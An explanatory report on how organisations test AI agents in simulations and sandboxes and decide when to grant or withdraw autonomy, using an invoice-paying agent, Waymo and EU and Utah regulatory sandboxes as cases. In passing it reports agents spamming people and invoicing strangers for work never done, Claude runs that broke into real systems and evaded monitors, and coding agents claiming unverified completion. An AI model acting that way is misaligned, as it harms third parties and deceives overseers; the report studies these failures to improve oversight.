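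The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because participants had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message lacked information the chatbot needed. Participants also failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions they received.

Simulated patients didn't show which problems real people would struggle with. How well they named conditions was unrelated to how well real people did with the same problem and chatbot. Their results also varied far too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of problem and chatbot they chose the right action either every time or never.

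Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models have long since surpassed. A newer chatbot may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants also weren't ill, and people in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. Readers can therefore infer little about current products from the percentages, but a developer who tests a new medical chatbot without human users would still miss this kind of failure.

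#### Customers who are too easy

A more recent comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used an agent that could take actions. In 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop. Then 31 AI models played the customers in the same tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

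The simulated customers were polite, gave all their details at the start and rarely complained. About 29% of messages from people were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. A person might open with a first name and a vague request for a return, while a simulated customer would supply an email address, an order number and a date, so the agent never had to work out what was missing.

Using a more capable model didn't reliably make the simulated customers more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to make it act more like a person, some habits improved but its overall resemblance to people fell. Seshadri and colleagues similarly found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that an agent's score depended on which model played the customer, and that the size of the error varied with task difficulty.

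For the invoice company, such a gap could leave staff with about 70 more supplier queries a month, if the agent handles 500 and resolves 64% of them instead of the expected 78%.

The study also compared the automatic grade, which checks whether the database ends in the expected state, with the customers' opinions. Customers considered 71% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers aren't perfect judges, since someone who gets a refund against the shop's policy may be delighted. An organisation needs both measures and should read the conversations where they differ.

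The people in this study were paid to play a role, and nearly all spoke English and lived in the United States. Real customers with their own money at stake may be more impatient, which would widen the gap, or more persistent, which would narrow it.

### A simulator that predicted well

Roboticists have studied the gap between simulation and reality for much longer, and one of their experiments shows how a poor simulator can become a good one. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy of it. They then tested nine navigation programs on a real robot in the laboratory and on a simulated one in the copy.

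At first, success in the simulated room barely predicted success in the real one. The correlation was 0.18, where 0 would mean no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The main cause was an error in the simulator that let robots slide along walls after hitting them. The programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot could not. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84. This figure may be somewhat optimistic, because they used the same comparisons to tune the simulator and to judge it.

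This was possible because the researchers measured how well the simulator predicted real results, which few builders of office simulations do, and used the mismatch to find and correct a specific error. The domain was also narrow enough to make this possible, with one type of robot doing one task in one room.

The third condition is the hardest for office work to meet because people's reactions change with experience. A supplier who has received two wrong payments will treat the next one differently, whereas a wall affects every robot the same way. Simulation should therefore best predict performance on the parts of a job that don't depend on other people's reactions, such as reading an invoice and matching it to an order.

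### Making a trial more representative

The easiest improvement is to use real past cases without cleaning them up. The invoice company should present last year's invoices in the order they arrived, with only the information staff had that day. If the copied database already contains a correction made a month later, the agent gets an answer that no employee had at the time. Past cases have one unavoidable weakness. If the agent emails a supplier whom the employee never contacted, there is no record of what the supplier would have replied.

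For work that involves other people, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents with simulated users on all the tasks, then with real people on a smaller set that includes easy and hard cases of each kind of task. If the agents rank differently with real people, the organisation should not use the simulated ranking to choose between them. It should also use different conversations to check the simulated users than it used to improve them.

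Longer runs matter most where mistakes accumulate. An accounts department works in monthly and quarterly cycles, so a one-week trial might miss the closing of the books. A simulated trial can cover three months of invoices in a few days of computing time, as long as the agent keeps its records and memory from one simulated day to the next.

According to ZenML, Andon Labs also makes what it calls digital clones, which are simulations that start from the current state of a real business. The agent inherits a real history of half-finished orders and old mistakes, and Andon Labs can run the same week many times. After the copy is made, though, the suppliers and customers are simulated.

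#### Running beside staff

A company can also test an agent on live cases without letting it act on them. The invoice agent would read each new invoice and record what it would have paid, while an employee does the job without seeing the agent's answer. This tests the agent on current, untidy cases with almost no risk of a wrong payment, although the agent needs read access to live data and could still leak it.

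When the agent and the employee disagree, either could be wrong, so the company should have a reviewer judge their answers without knowing whose is whose. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 2,000 invoices in a month, and the reviewer sides with the employee on 40 and with the agent on 20. The agent then made at least 40 mistakes (2%) and the employee at least 20 (1%). Counting every disagreement as the agent's mistake would have put the agent's error rate at 3%. The reviewer should also check some of the invoices on which the agent and the employee agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

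Running an agent beside staff doesn't show what happens after the agent makes a mistake. If it gets a payment wrong, for example, the employee's correct payment still goes out, so no supplier complains and the agent never has to repair the damage.

#### Small tests in the real world

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues for testing AI on a few long, messy, real tasks and studying the results closely. In the first such test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in only once, and that intervention was avoidable. Such a test can reveal an ability before standard benchmarks do, but a single success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again.

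Real tests can also burden people who never agreed to take part. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the start-up Bottleneck Labs describes giving seven agents $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the agents had no revenue and had sent 2,797 spam emails. One had also invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it hadn't done. The start-up voided the invoices. The invoice company can avoid most of this by using only suppliers who have agreed to take part and having an employee approve every message.

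#### Measuring the gap

An organisation should write down what the trial predicts and compare that with later results. *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, asks for test environments that let researchers establish when to trust a simulated result. A company can do a simple version of this. If three versions of the invoice agent each score two to four points lower when working with staff than in the trial, the company can expect a similar drop from the next version. If the drops are one, eight and three points, the trial score alone is a poor basis for a decision.

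The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from models that are no longer current. The ratings below are therefore provisional.

| Finding in a trial | Does it transfer? | Strength of evidence | How to improve transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a narrow task, in a simulator checked against real results | Well | Moderate for robots (nine programs in one room); weak for office work | Use real past cases, and keep correcting the simulator |
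| A type of mistake, such as losing track of orders | Probably well | Weak: one similar pair of cases, in a simulated shop and a real café | Make runs longer, and look for the same mistake in live work |
| Success with no user involved | Poorly when people will use the system | Strong for the 2024 chatbots; untested for current ones | Test with real users |
| Success with simulated users | Poorly, and usually too high | Moderate: 451 people, but mainly one agent | Have real people repeat some easy and hard tasks |
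| Passing an automatic grader | Poorly | Moderate: 296 patches, from models up to 2025 | Have experts grade a sample without knowing who did the work |
| The ranking of several agents, in an unchecked simulator | Unpredictably | Moderate for robots; weak for business agents | Repeat the ranking on live cases, beside staff |
| Profit or other results over months | Unpredictably | Weak: few businesses, and tasks that differ from the simulation | Run for at least one full business cycle, and compare with a person doing the same job |

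## Deciding when an ability may leave the trial

An organisation can promote an agent without noticing. If somebody raises a payment limit from $500 to $600 or connects a new tool, the agent can do something that no trial covered. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a definition that would catch this, under which a change needs the promotion procedure if it allows even one consequential action that the old limits would have blocked.

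### From trial to everyday use in six steps

Suppose the invoice company wants its agent to pay small invoices with nobody checking first. It could proceed like this:

1. State one specific claim. Nobody can test "the agent is good at invoices". They can test "the agent pays invoices under $500 from approved suppliers, in the right amount and to the right account".
2. Set the threshold before testing. The company decides that it will accept a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and that a single payment to an unapproved account ends the attempt.
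3. Test the claim in the sandbox, on cases that nobody used to develop the agent.
4. Let the agent propose payments on live invoices without making them, while staff do the work as usual.
5. Let the agent handle a small share of real invoices, with an employee approving each payment. Software should pick these at random, because staff might give the agent the easy ones.
6. Drop the approval for that share, then widen it in stages and check a sample of finished payments at each stage.

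The fifth step is the first in which the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own payments, so it is not redundant after the fourth. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* makes the general point that evidence of good analysis does not show that an agent will execute well.

Each month the company receives about 1,400 invoices under $500, so collecting 3,000 proposals takes just over two months. If it then gives the agent 5% of these invoices, collecting 300 real payments will take more than four months. With 20%, it will take about a month. The larger share adds little risk as long as the employee actually reviews each payment.

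Some frameworks also set a minimum time. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. A minimum time can expose problems that might not appear in one month, however many cases are tested, such as errors in closing the quarterly accounts.

### How many clean runs are enough

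The rule that *n* clean runs leave a failure rate of up to 3/*n* plausible comes from a short calculation. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

At any higher failure rate, a clean result would have been quite a surprise.

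| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as | Wrong payments this allows, at 1,400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 14 a month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3 every two months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every seven months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every six years |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs, which is feasible for common mistakes but not for rare disasters. Anthropic initially found 6 runs in 141,006 in which Claude had broken into real systems. If an agent did something equally serious at that rate, a trial of 300 runs would have only a 1.3% chance of including even one case. A 95% chance would require about 70,000 runs.

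A failure during the trial doesn't have to end it, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate. With one failure in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, and the company would need roughly 470 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1%. The company should decide in advance whether it will extend the trial after a failure.

The decision should also take every attempt into account. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developers repeat the 300-run test ten times, making small changes that don't help in between, the chance that at least one attempt has no failures is about 40%. Reporting only that attempt would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

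### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The 3/*n* rule is a best case, because its assumptions rarely hold.

Runs are often not independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same evaluation and attacked the same company, so they are closer to one event than to four. Suppose the invoice company's 3,000 test invoices come from 30 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent gets a given layout either always right or always wrong. The company has then in effect run 30 tests, and even if the agent passes them all, it could still fail on about one layout in ten.

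Conditions also change in ways that last year's cases don't cover. A new supplier, a new tax rule or a criminal who has learned how the agent reads invoices can suddenly raise the failure rate.

Finally, some failures go undetected. Anthropic's first search missed a seventh run. Anthropic also tested newer monitors on three of the break-ins, and they missed Mythos 5's break-in, the one that worried Anthropic most. If the invoice company's checks catch only half of all wrong payments, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 1 in 500 on the failure rate, instead of 1 in 1,000. The company should therefore check the agent's payments against bank statements and suppliers' accounts as well as the agent's own record.

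### How a payment cap can justify promotion

The acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. The table assumes that the agent has had 3,000 clean runs on each group of invoices, that every payment is as large as its group allows, and that the company loses the whole payment whenever the agent makes a mistake.

| Invoices | Number a month | Wrong payments a month, upper estimate | Largest payment | Loss a month, upper estimate |
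|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 1,400 | 1.4 | $500 | $700 |
| All others | 600 | 0.6 | $80,000 | $48,000 |

Each invoice takes two minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, so letting the agent pay the small invoices alone saves the company about $1,900 a month. That is more than the upper estimate of the loss. Letting it pay the large invoices alone would save only $800 a month. Most large invoices are far below $80,000, but even if they average $5,000, the upper estimate of the loss is $3,000 a month.

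More testing can't realistically close this gap. To bring the upper estimate for large invoices down to $700, the company would need about 206,000 clean runs, or more than 28 years' worth of its large invoices. With the cap, the evidence is strong enough to justify promotion for small invoices, but it is too weak for large ones.

A cap also helps when the statistics are wrong. Suppose an update makes every payment go to the wrong account. The failure rate from an earlier trial wouldn't predict this, but a limit on the day's total would still restrict the loss. If small payments average $200 and a normal day's total is $14,000, a daily limit of $15,000 would seldom block legitimate payments. An employee who compares the account with the invoices every evening would discover the problem after a loss of at most $15,000. With a monthly check, the loss could reach $300,000. The company can decide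 whether it could survive a $15,000 loss without knowing how likely one is.

The bank has to enforce these limits, not the agent. The company also needs a limit per supplier, or an $8,000 invoice could go out as 17 payments of under $500. Payment limits don't prevent harms that have no natural cap in dollars, such as the agent leaking every supplier's account number in one message.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, the conditions a promotion policy may set include value limits that rise in stages. The company might raise the limit from $500 to $2,000 after a good year, but on the definition above that is a new promotion and needs its own evidence.

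### When to go back a level

Most proposals make demotion much easier than promotion. Under *HAIF*, any team member can demote an agent without formal approval, and a single critical error is enough. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent automatically loses autonomy in a skill when quality falls, and regains it only with a person's authorisation. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, starts a review if staff often override the agent. That review can end in demotion, even before anyone has confirmed an error.

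The invoice company could write its conditions as follows.

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The agent pays an unapproved account | Stops all its payments and investigates |
| Three or more ordinary errors in a month | Has an employee approve every payment again |
| The model or its instructions change | Reruns the sandbox test, then goes back to proposals for a while |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Treats it as a new claim and starts from the first step |
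| A new kind of invoice arrives, for example after a merger | Sends those invoices to an employee until it has tested the agent on them |
| Reviewers miss planted errors or fall behind | Cuts the agent's share to what they can check |
| A year passes without a new test | Treats the old evidence as expired |

The threshold of three errors is a compromise. If the agent's true error rate is 1 in 2,000, it will make at least one mistake in about half of all months, so demoting it after every mistake would change its level constantly. At that rate, it will make three or more in only about 3% of months. If its error rate rises tenfold, it will make that many in 97% of months. The threshold works only for errors that somebody notices and the company can tolerate.

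An average can hide a low score on one measure, so an organisation should set a demotion trigger for each measure it cares about. In a small pilot for *The Digital Apprentice*, an AI judge rated an agent's advice on six measures. On requests about new topics, the average was still 0.930 out of 1, but the score for giving a clear next step was only 0.770.

The condition on model changes is the hardest to meet. The company needs more than three months to get through the first five steps, so if it switches to a new model every three months and starts again each time, the agent will never pay anything on its own. The company can keep an old version for longer, if the developer allows it. Or it can shorten the repeated trial by running the old and new versions on the same cases and examining only the invoices where they differ. This is a reasonable way to check for ordinary errors, but the company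 learns little from it about how the new model behaves in situations the cases don't contain.

Demotion also requires people who can take the work back. Processing the agent's small invoices would take an employee two hours and 20 minutes a day. If the company has given that time to other work and nobody remembers the procedure, it will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

### Evidence requirements for coding agents

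*Soei*, a proposal by two engineers at Intel, ties each autonomy level for coding agents to evidence that the agent has to produce first.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | A record of which edits took effect, and the share of work handed back unchecked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim of completion either verified or flagged; few unchecked hand-backs; no leaked credentials |
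| L3 | Run several sessions and agents that build on each other's work | An exact history of each file they pass on; at least 95% of completion claims verified |
| L4 | Merge and release code within set rules | Signed records for each product, results checked against known answers, a log that others can replay, and automatic loss of the level if results get worse |

An agent would automatically lose its autonomy level for a class of task if repeat tests or results from real use crossed a threshold, for example because a new model returned more unchecked work.

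Only the recorder exists, and the engineers haven't tested the levels, promotions or demotions. They ran the recorder on 45 sessions by one developer and found that agents had checked their work after the last edit in 136 of the 322 tasks they marked as complete, or 42%. The target for L3 is 95%. The developer may have tested some of the other tasks by hand, which the recorder couldn't detect. The recorder also counts a failed check as proof, because it logs only that a check ran. The engineers say that L2 and above need a recorder that distinguishes passed checks from failed ones.

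*The Digital Apprentice* gives a more exact formula for promotion. The rate at which people correct the agent must be both low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Such rules are hard to write. Taken literally, this one would hold back an agent that needed no corrections in either period. A low rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped looking, so the paper recommends planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The paper's pilot didn't test promotion either.

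There are sensible designs for giving software agents more autonomy, but so far almost no results. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) compare their four stages of agent autonomy to the development of driverless cars, which have a much longer record.

### What driverless cars show

California requires companies to introduce self-driving vehicles in three stages. Under rules described by the state's motor vehicle agency, the DMV, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles of driving for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

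The company must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). According to the same source, seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation or different days of operation, require a modified permit with additional miles and documents.

Early on, crash-free mileage alone is weak evidence that a driverless car is safe. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by a US road-safety institute, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company. That was 68% below the human rate, which works out to roughly four such crashes per million miles. A car that drove only as well as a person would have a two-in-three chance of covering 100,000 miles without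 one, and a car that crashed twice as often would still have a 45% chance. By the 3/*n* rule, a company needs about 750,000 miles without such a crash to show that its car beats human drivers, so at first the decision has to rest mostly on the safety case.

With enough miles, the evidence becomes strong. IIHS found that Waymo's robotaxis had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Both studies depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. The results also varied by city, so good results in one place didn't guarantee the same margin in another. The overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few data, it was 4% above.

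#### The freeway ban as a demotion

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove into closed construction areas on highways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, made corrections and gradually resumed them from late July.

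The corrections didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo, which says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market.

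This demotion was well designed because it removed only one ability and the DMV acted on near-misses, before anyone was hurt. Waymo could go on giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Its excellent average safety record did not justify keeping the ability, because the average covered all kinds of driving and provided very little evidence about safety in construction zones.

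The return in July is the part to avoid. To get its permission back, Waymo now has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The invoice company could apply the same principle. If it demotes the agent for paying an invoice twice, it should test the agent on several hundred duplicate invoices before restoring it, because 3,000 more ordinary invoices would be weak evidence that the agent is ready.

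#### What carries over to software agents

| | Driverless cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Miles | No common unit, because tasks differ in length and stakes |
| Failures | Crashes, which companies have to report | Errors that may go unnoticed for months |
| Human comparison | 222 billion miles in the IIHS study | Seldom measured |
| Damage from one failure | Hard to limit, except by speed and location | Often possible to limit through permissions |
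| Cost of more tests | High | Low, if copied cases are enough |
| Deliberate attacks | Occasional | Common wherever agents handle money or data |

The stages, the removal of single abilities, and the requirement for new evidence after a change all carry over well to AI agents. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes so often that its past miles may not be good evidence of how its cars drive today. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to an office agent whose whole model may change at once.

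The statistics carry over less well from self-driving cars to software agents, because fraudsters look for an agent's weaknesses. A fraudster who finds an invoice that fools the agent will send it again, so a failure that was one in 10,000 last month can become a daily event. However, an organisation can limit the damage from an agent's mistake to, say, $500, which nobody can do for a car crash. It should make the most of this advantage, because it will almost never have as much evidence as Waymo.

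### Who should decide

In California, an outside agency, the DMV, decides. Covington notes that it can refuse or revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, so it has a lot of discretion. Most organisations promoting an agent have no such agency, so they have to keep the decision separate from the people proposing the promotion. At the invoice company, the accounts manager could propose the promotion, somebody outside the department could check the evidence, and the finance director, who would have to answer for the losses, could decide. *The Digital Apprentice* requires a recorded human approval for each promotion and doesn't let the agent promote itself. Demoting an agent, like stopping a trial, should need no permission.

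The pressure to promote an agent early comes mostly from what people can see. Every month's budget shows the $1,900 that the company would save, but not the losses that caution prevented. A rival may also have promoted its own agent already. People can also be biased against promotion, since the employee who approves the payments may fear for their job if the agent passes.

A threshold set beforehand makes this pressure easier to resist. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because early tests could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability; proof that the model was dangerous was not required. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". A company can still change a threshold it set itself, so the record should show who changed it, when and why.

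Waiting can also cause harm. If driverless cars already cause about 80% fewer injury crashes than people do, delaying their expansion until they are "magnitudes safer", as Reimer thinks companies should, would leave more people riding with human drivers. The stakes are lower for the invoice company, which loses $1,900 for each month of delay. Before the trial starts, it should put that figure in the plan next to the loss it is willing to risk, and agree that the agent will stay at its current level if the deadline passes without the required evidence.

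## Regulatory sandboxes and what they have shown

Most organisations that promote an agent have no outside agency to check the decision. A regulatory sandbox can provide one during a supervised trial, but it doesn't replace technical isolation.

### From British finance to the AI Act

Regulatory sandboxes date from 2016, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one for companies with new financial technology (fintech). Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, notes that regulators later used them in transport, energy, telecommunications and health. The European Commission included sandboxes in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and by 2022 the UK and Norway had sandboxes for AI products.

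Supporters of regulatory sandboxes expect companies to learn how to comply with the law, regulators to learn enough to write better rules, and customers to get safer products. A sandbox can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a company might learn exactly what the law requires of its agent and still sell one that makes harmful mistakes.

### A company's route through the EU scheme

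The AI Act's scheme is for organisations that develop AI systems, so the invoice company couldn't join with an agent it had simply bought. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Suppose, then, that a start-up has built an agent that screens job applications. The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* sets out the main rules as amended in 2026. The start-up would go through six steps:

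1. It applies. Taking part is voluntary. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, the Commission's draft rules admit only systems that are not yet on the market.
2. It agrees a plan with the national authority. The draft rules require the plan to cover objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards.
3. It develops and tests the agent under supervision. The authority advises on risks and on what the Act requires. Job applications contain personal data, so the data-protection authority takes part as well.
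4. If the plan provides for it, the agent handles real applications.
5. If the tests reveal a significant risk, the start-up has to reduce it. If nothing works, the authority can suspend the tests or end them.
6. It leaves with an exit report on what it did, what happened and what the authority learned.

The start-up can use the exit report to help show that it complies with the Act. The bodies that check products before and after sale must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent, but the Act doesn't require them to approve the product.

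The main legal relief is that authorities can't fine the start-up for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers other laws, such as data-protection law, only if the authority responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. The start-up remains liable for damage to others, so a candidate whom the agent wrongly rejects could still sue where the law otherwise allows it.

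The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) describes two further advantages. Small companies and start-ups join for free, although authorities may recover exceptional costs. Participants can also process personal data for projects in the public interest if they need the data, keep it secure, don't share it outside the sandbox and delete it afterwards.

A customer should read the exit report before giving the start-up much credit for taking part. The report may describe serious problems, and it becomes public only if the start-up and the authority both agree. If the start-up advertises its participation but won't show the report, the customer knows only that a regulator once supervised some tests.

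### What changed in 2026

The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox operating by 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Article 57 deadline to 2 August 2027, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also reports. A country can meet the requirement by sharing a sandbox with its neighbours.

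The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, to run an EU-wide regulatory sandbox. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the Commission's proposal, gave 2028 as its expected start. The final article gives no date and does not require the AI Office to set one up.

A third change expands testing outside regulatory sandboxes. Article 60 already let companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions, including those used in hiring. The Omnibus extended this to high-risk AI in many products already covered by EU safety rules. For products under certain separate laws, each country decides whether to allow such tests and must notify the Commission of its safeguards first. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the new provisions from 2 August 2026. Companies in many countries may therefore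 be able to test high-risk systems on the public, subject to safeguards, a year before those countries must have a regulatory sandbox.

#### Which national schemes operate

Spain has the most advanced scheme in the EU. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and by December the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. In an August 2025 count by the researcher Deirdre Ahern, cited by Marcelin, Spain's was the only scheme in operation. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures account for 26 of the 27 members. There was still only one scheme in operation in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

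The Future of Life Institute already called Denmark's scheme operational in May 2025. The sources probably disagree on whether a scheme that began outside the AI Act counts. A company that wants to join should ask the authority whether its scheme offers the exit report and the protection from fines in Article 57, because a scheme called a sandbox may offer only advice.

### What American schemes relax

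The EU protects sandbox participants from fines but mostly leaves the underlying rules in place. American schemes tend to go further. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, for example, can adjust how an existing rule applies to one company's product for a limited, supervised period. The legislature created the office in May 2024 to study AI, protect the public and foster innovation, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

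Its early agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created their own frameworks. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers obtain temporary waivers of federal regulations.

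| Scheme | What it relaxes | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines for infringing the Act, and sometimes fines under other laws | A limited time, set in the plan |
| Utah, agreement with Doctronic | Enforcement of specific state rules on who may practise medicine and how | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more |
| Proposed SANDBOX Act | Federal regulations, by waiver | Ten years |

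The length of a waiver matters more for AI than for most products. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a ten-year waiver could cover 20 models, but the evidence behind it would come from the first. A long waiver is reasonable only if each major change triggers a new test, as in the conditions for demotion described earlier.

A state can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether an AI system that prescribes drugs is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before its pilot began. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Utah's medical pilots therefore depend partly on an FDA position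 that could change.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, gives the company legal relief and gradually increases its AI's autonomy. A patient whose prescription is running out proves their identity and uploads a photo of the label. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

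Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals. It also will not discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Data-protection law still applies, and injured patients can sue. Doctronic has to report to the state every month, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

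This shifts responsibility from the doctor to the company. A doctor who approves renewals carelessly normally risks their licence, which helps protect patients. Under the agreement, patients have to rely more on the company's fear of being sued or losing the agreement.

#### Three stages of review

In September 2026 Utah began another pilot, with Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams. It has similar stages.

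| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: a doctor reviews each decision before it takes effect | Up to 100 patients: a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: a doctor reviews every decision afterwards | 500 patients: a doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample every week |

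The stages resemble the last steps of the invoice agent's promotion procedure. The second stage provides most of the statistical evidence. If each patient has one renewal and doctors find no dangerous decisions among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After another 1,000 without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. In the second stage, though, patients may receive a wrong renewal before a doctor sees it.

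In the third stage, doctors would take a long time to find a rare error. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one dangerous mistake in each thousand, doctors who read a random 5% would find a mistake about every 20 months. Doctronic also plans to have an AI system review every interaction, so the later stages will depend heavily on how well that system works.

With 100 patients and no errors, Nolla's error rate could still be 3%, but its worst likely outcome is milder than Doctronic's, which makes its smaller numbers easier to defend. Nolla's system can choose only from treatments that people have approved beforehand, and it excludes severe acne and oral drugs. Doctronic's list of 192 entries is much more varied, and includes vitamin D but also blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, for which a mistaken renewal could be far more serious. A single error rate for the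 whole list would hide this difference, so Utah could ask for separate results for the riskiest drugs.

The agreement's review plan lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark for any of them and no result that would send the system back a stage. It is also unclear how many cases doctors review in the second stage. The agreement requires them to review every case, but Doctronic says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that they review a 10% sample. If one renewal in 100 were wrong, a full review of 1,000 renewals would find about ten errors, and a 10% sample would find about one.

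#### The first results

Doctronic's figures for the first five months, published in May 2026, cover the stage in which doctors review every decision beforehand. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the remaining cases the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor then looked at the request. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

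The 97% agreement rate is less informative than the 91% rate. A second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If the first doctor had wrongly approved a renewal, the second review would not have caught the mistake. A fairer test would also send the second doctor a random selection of approved cases, without revealing the first doctor's decision.

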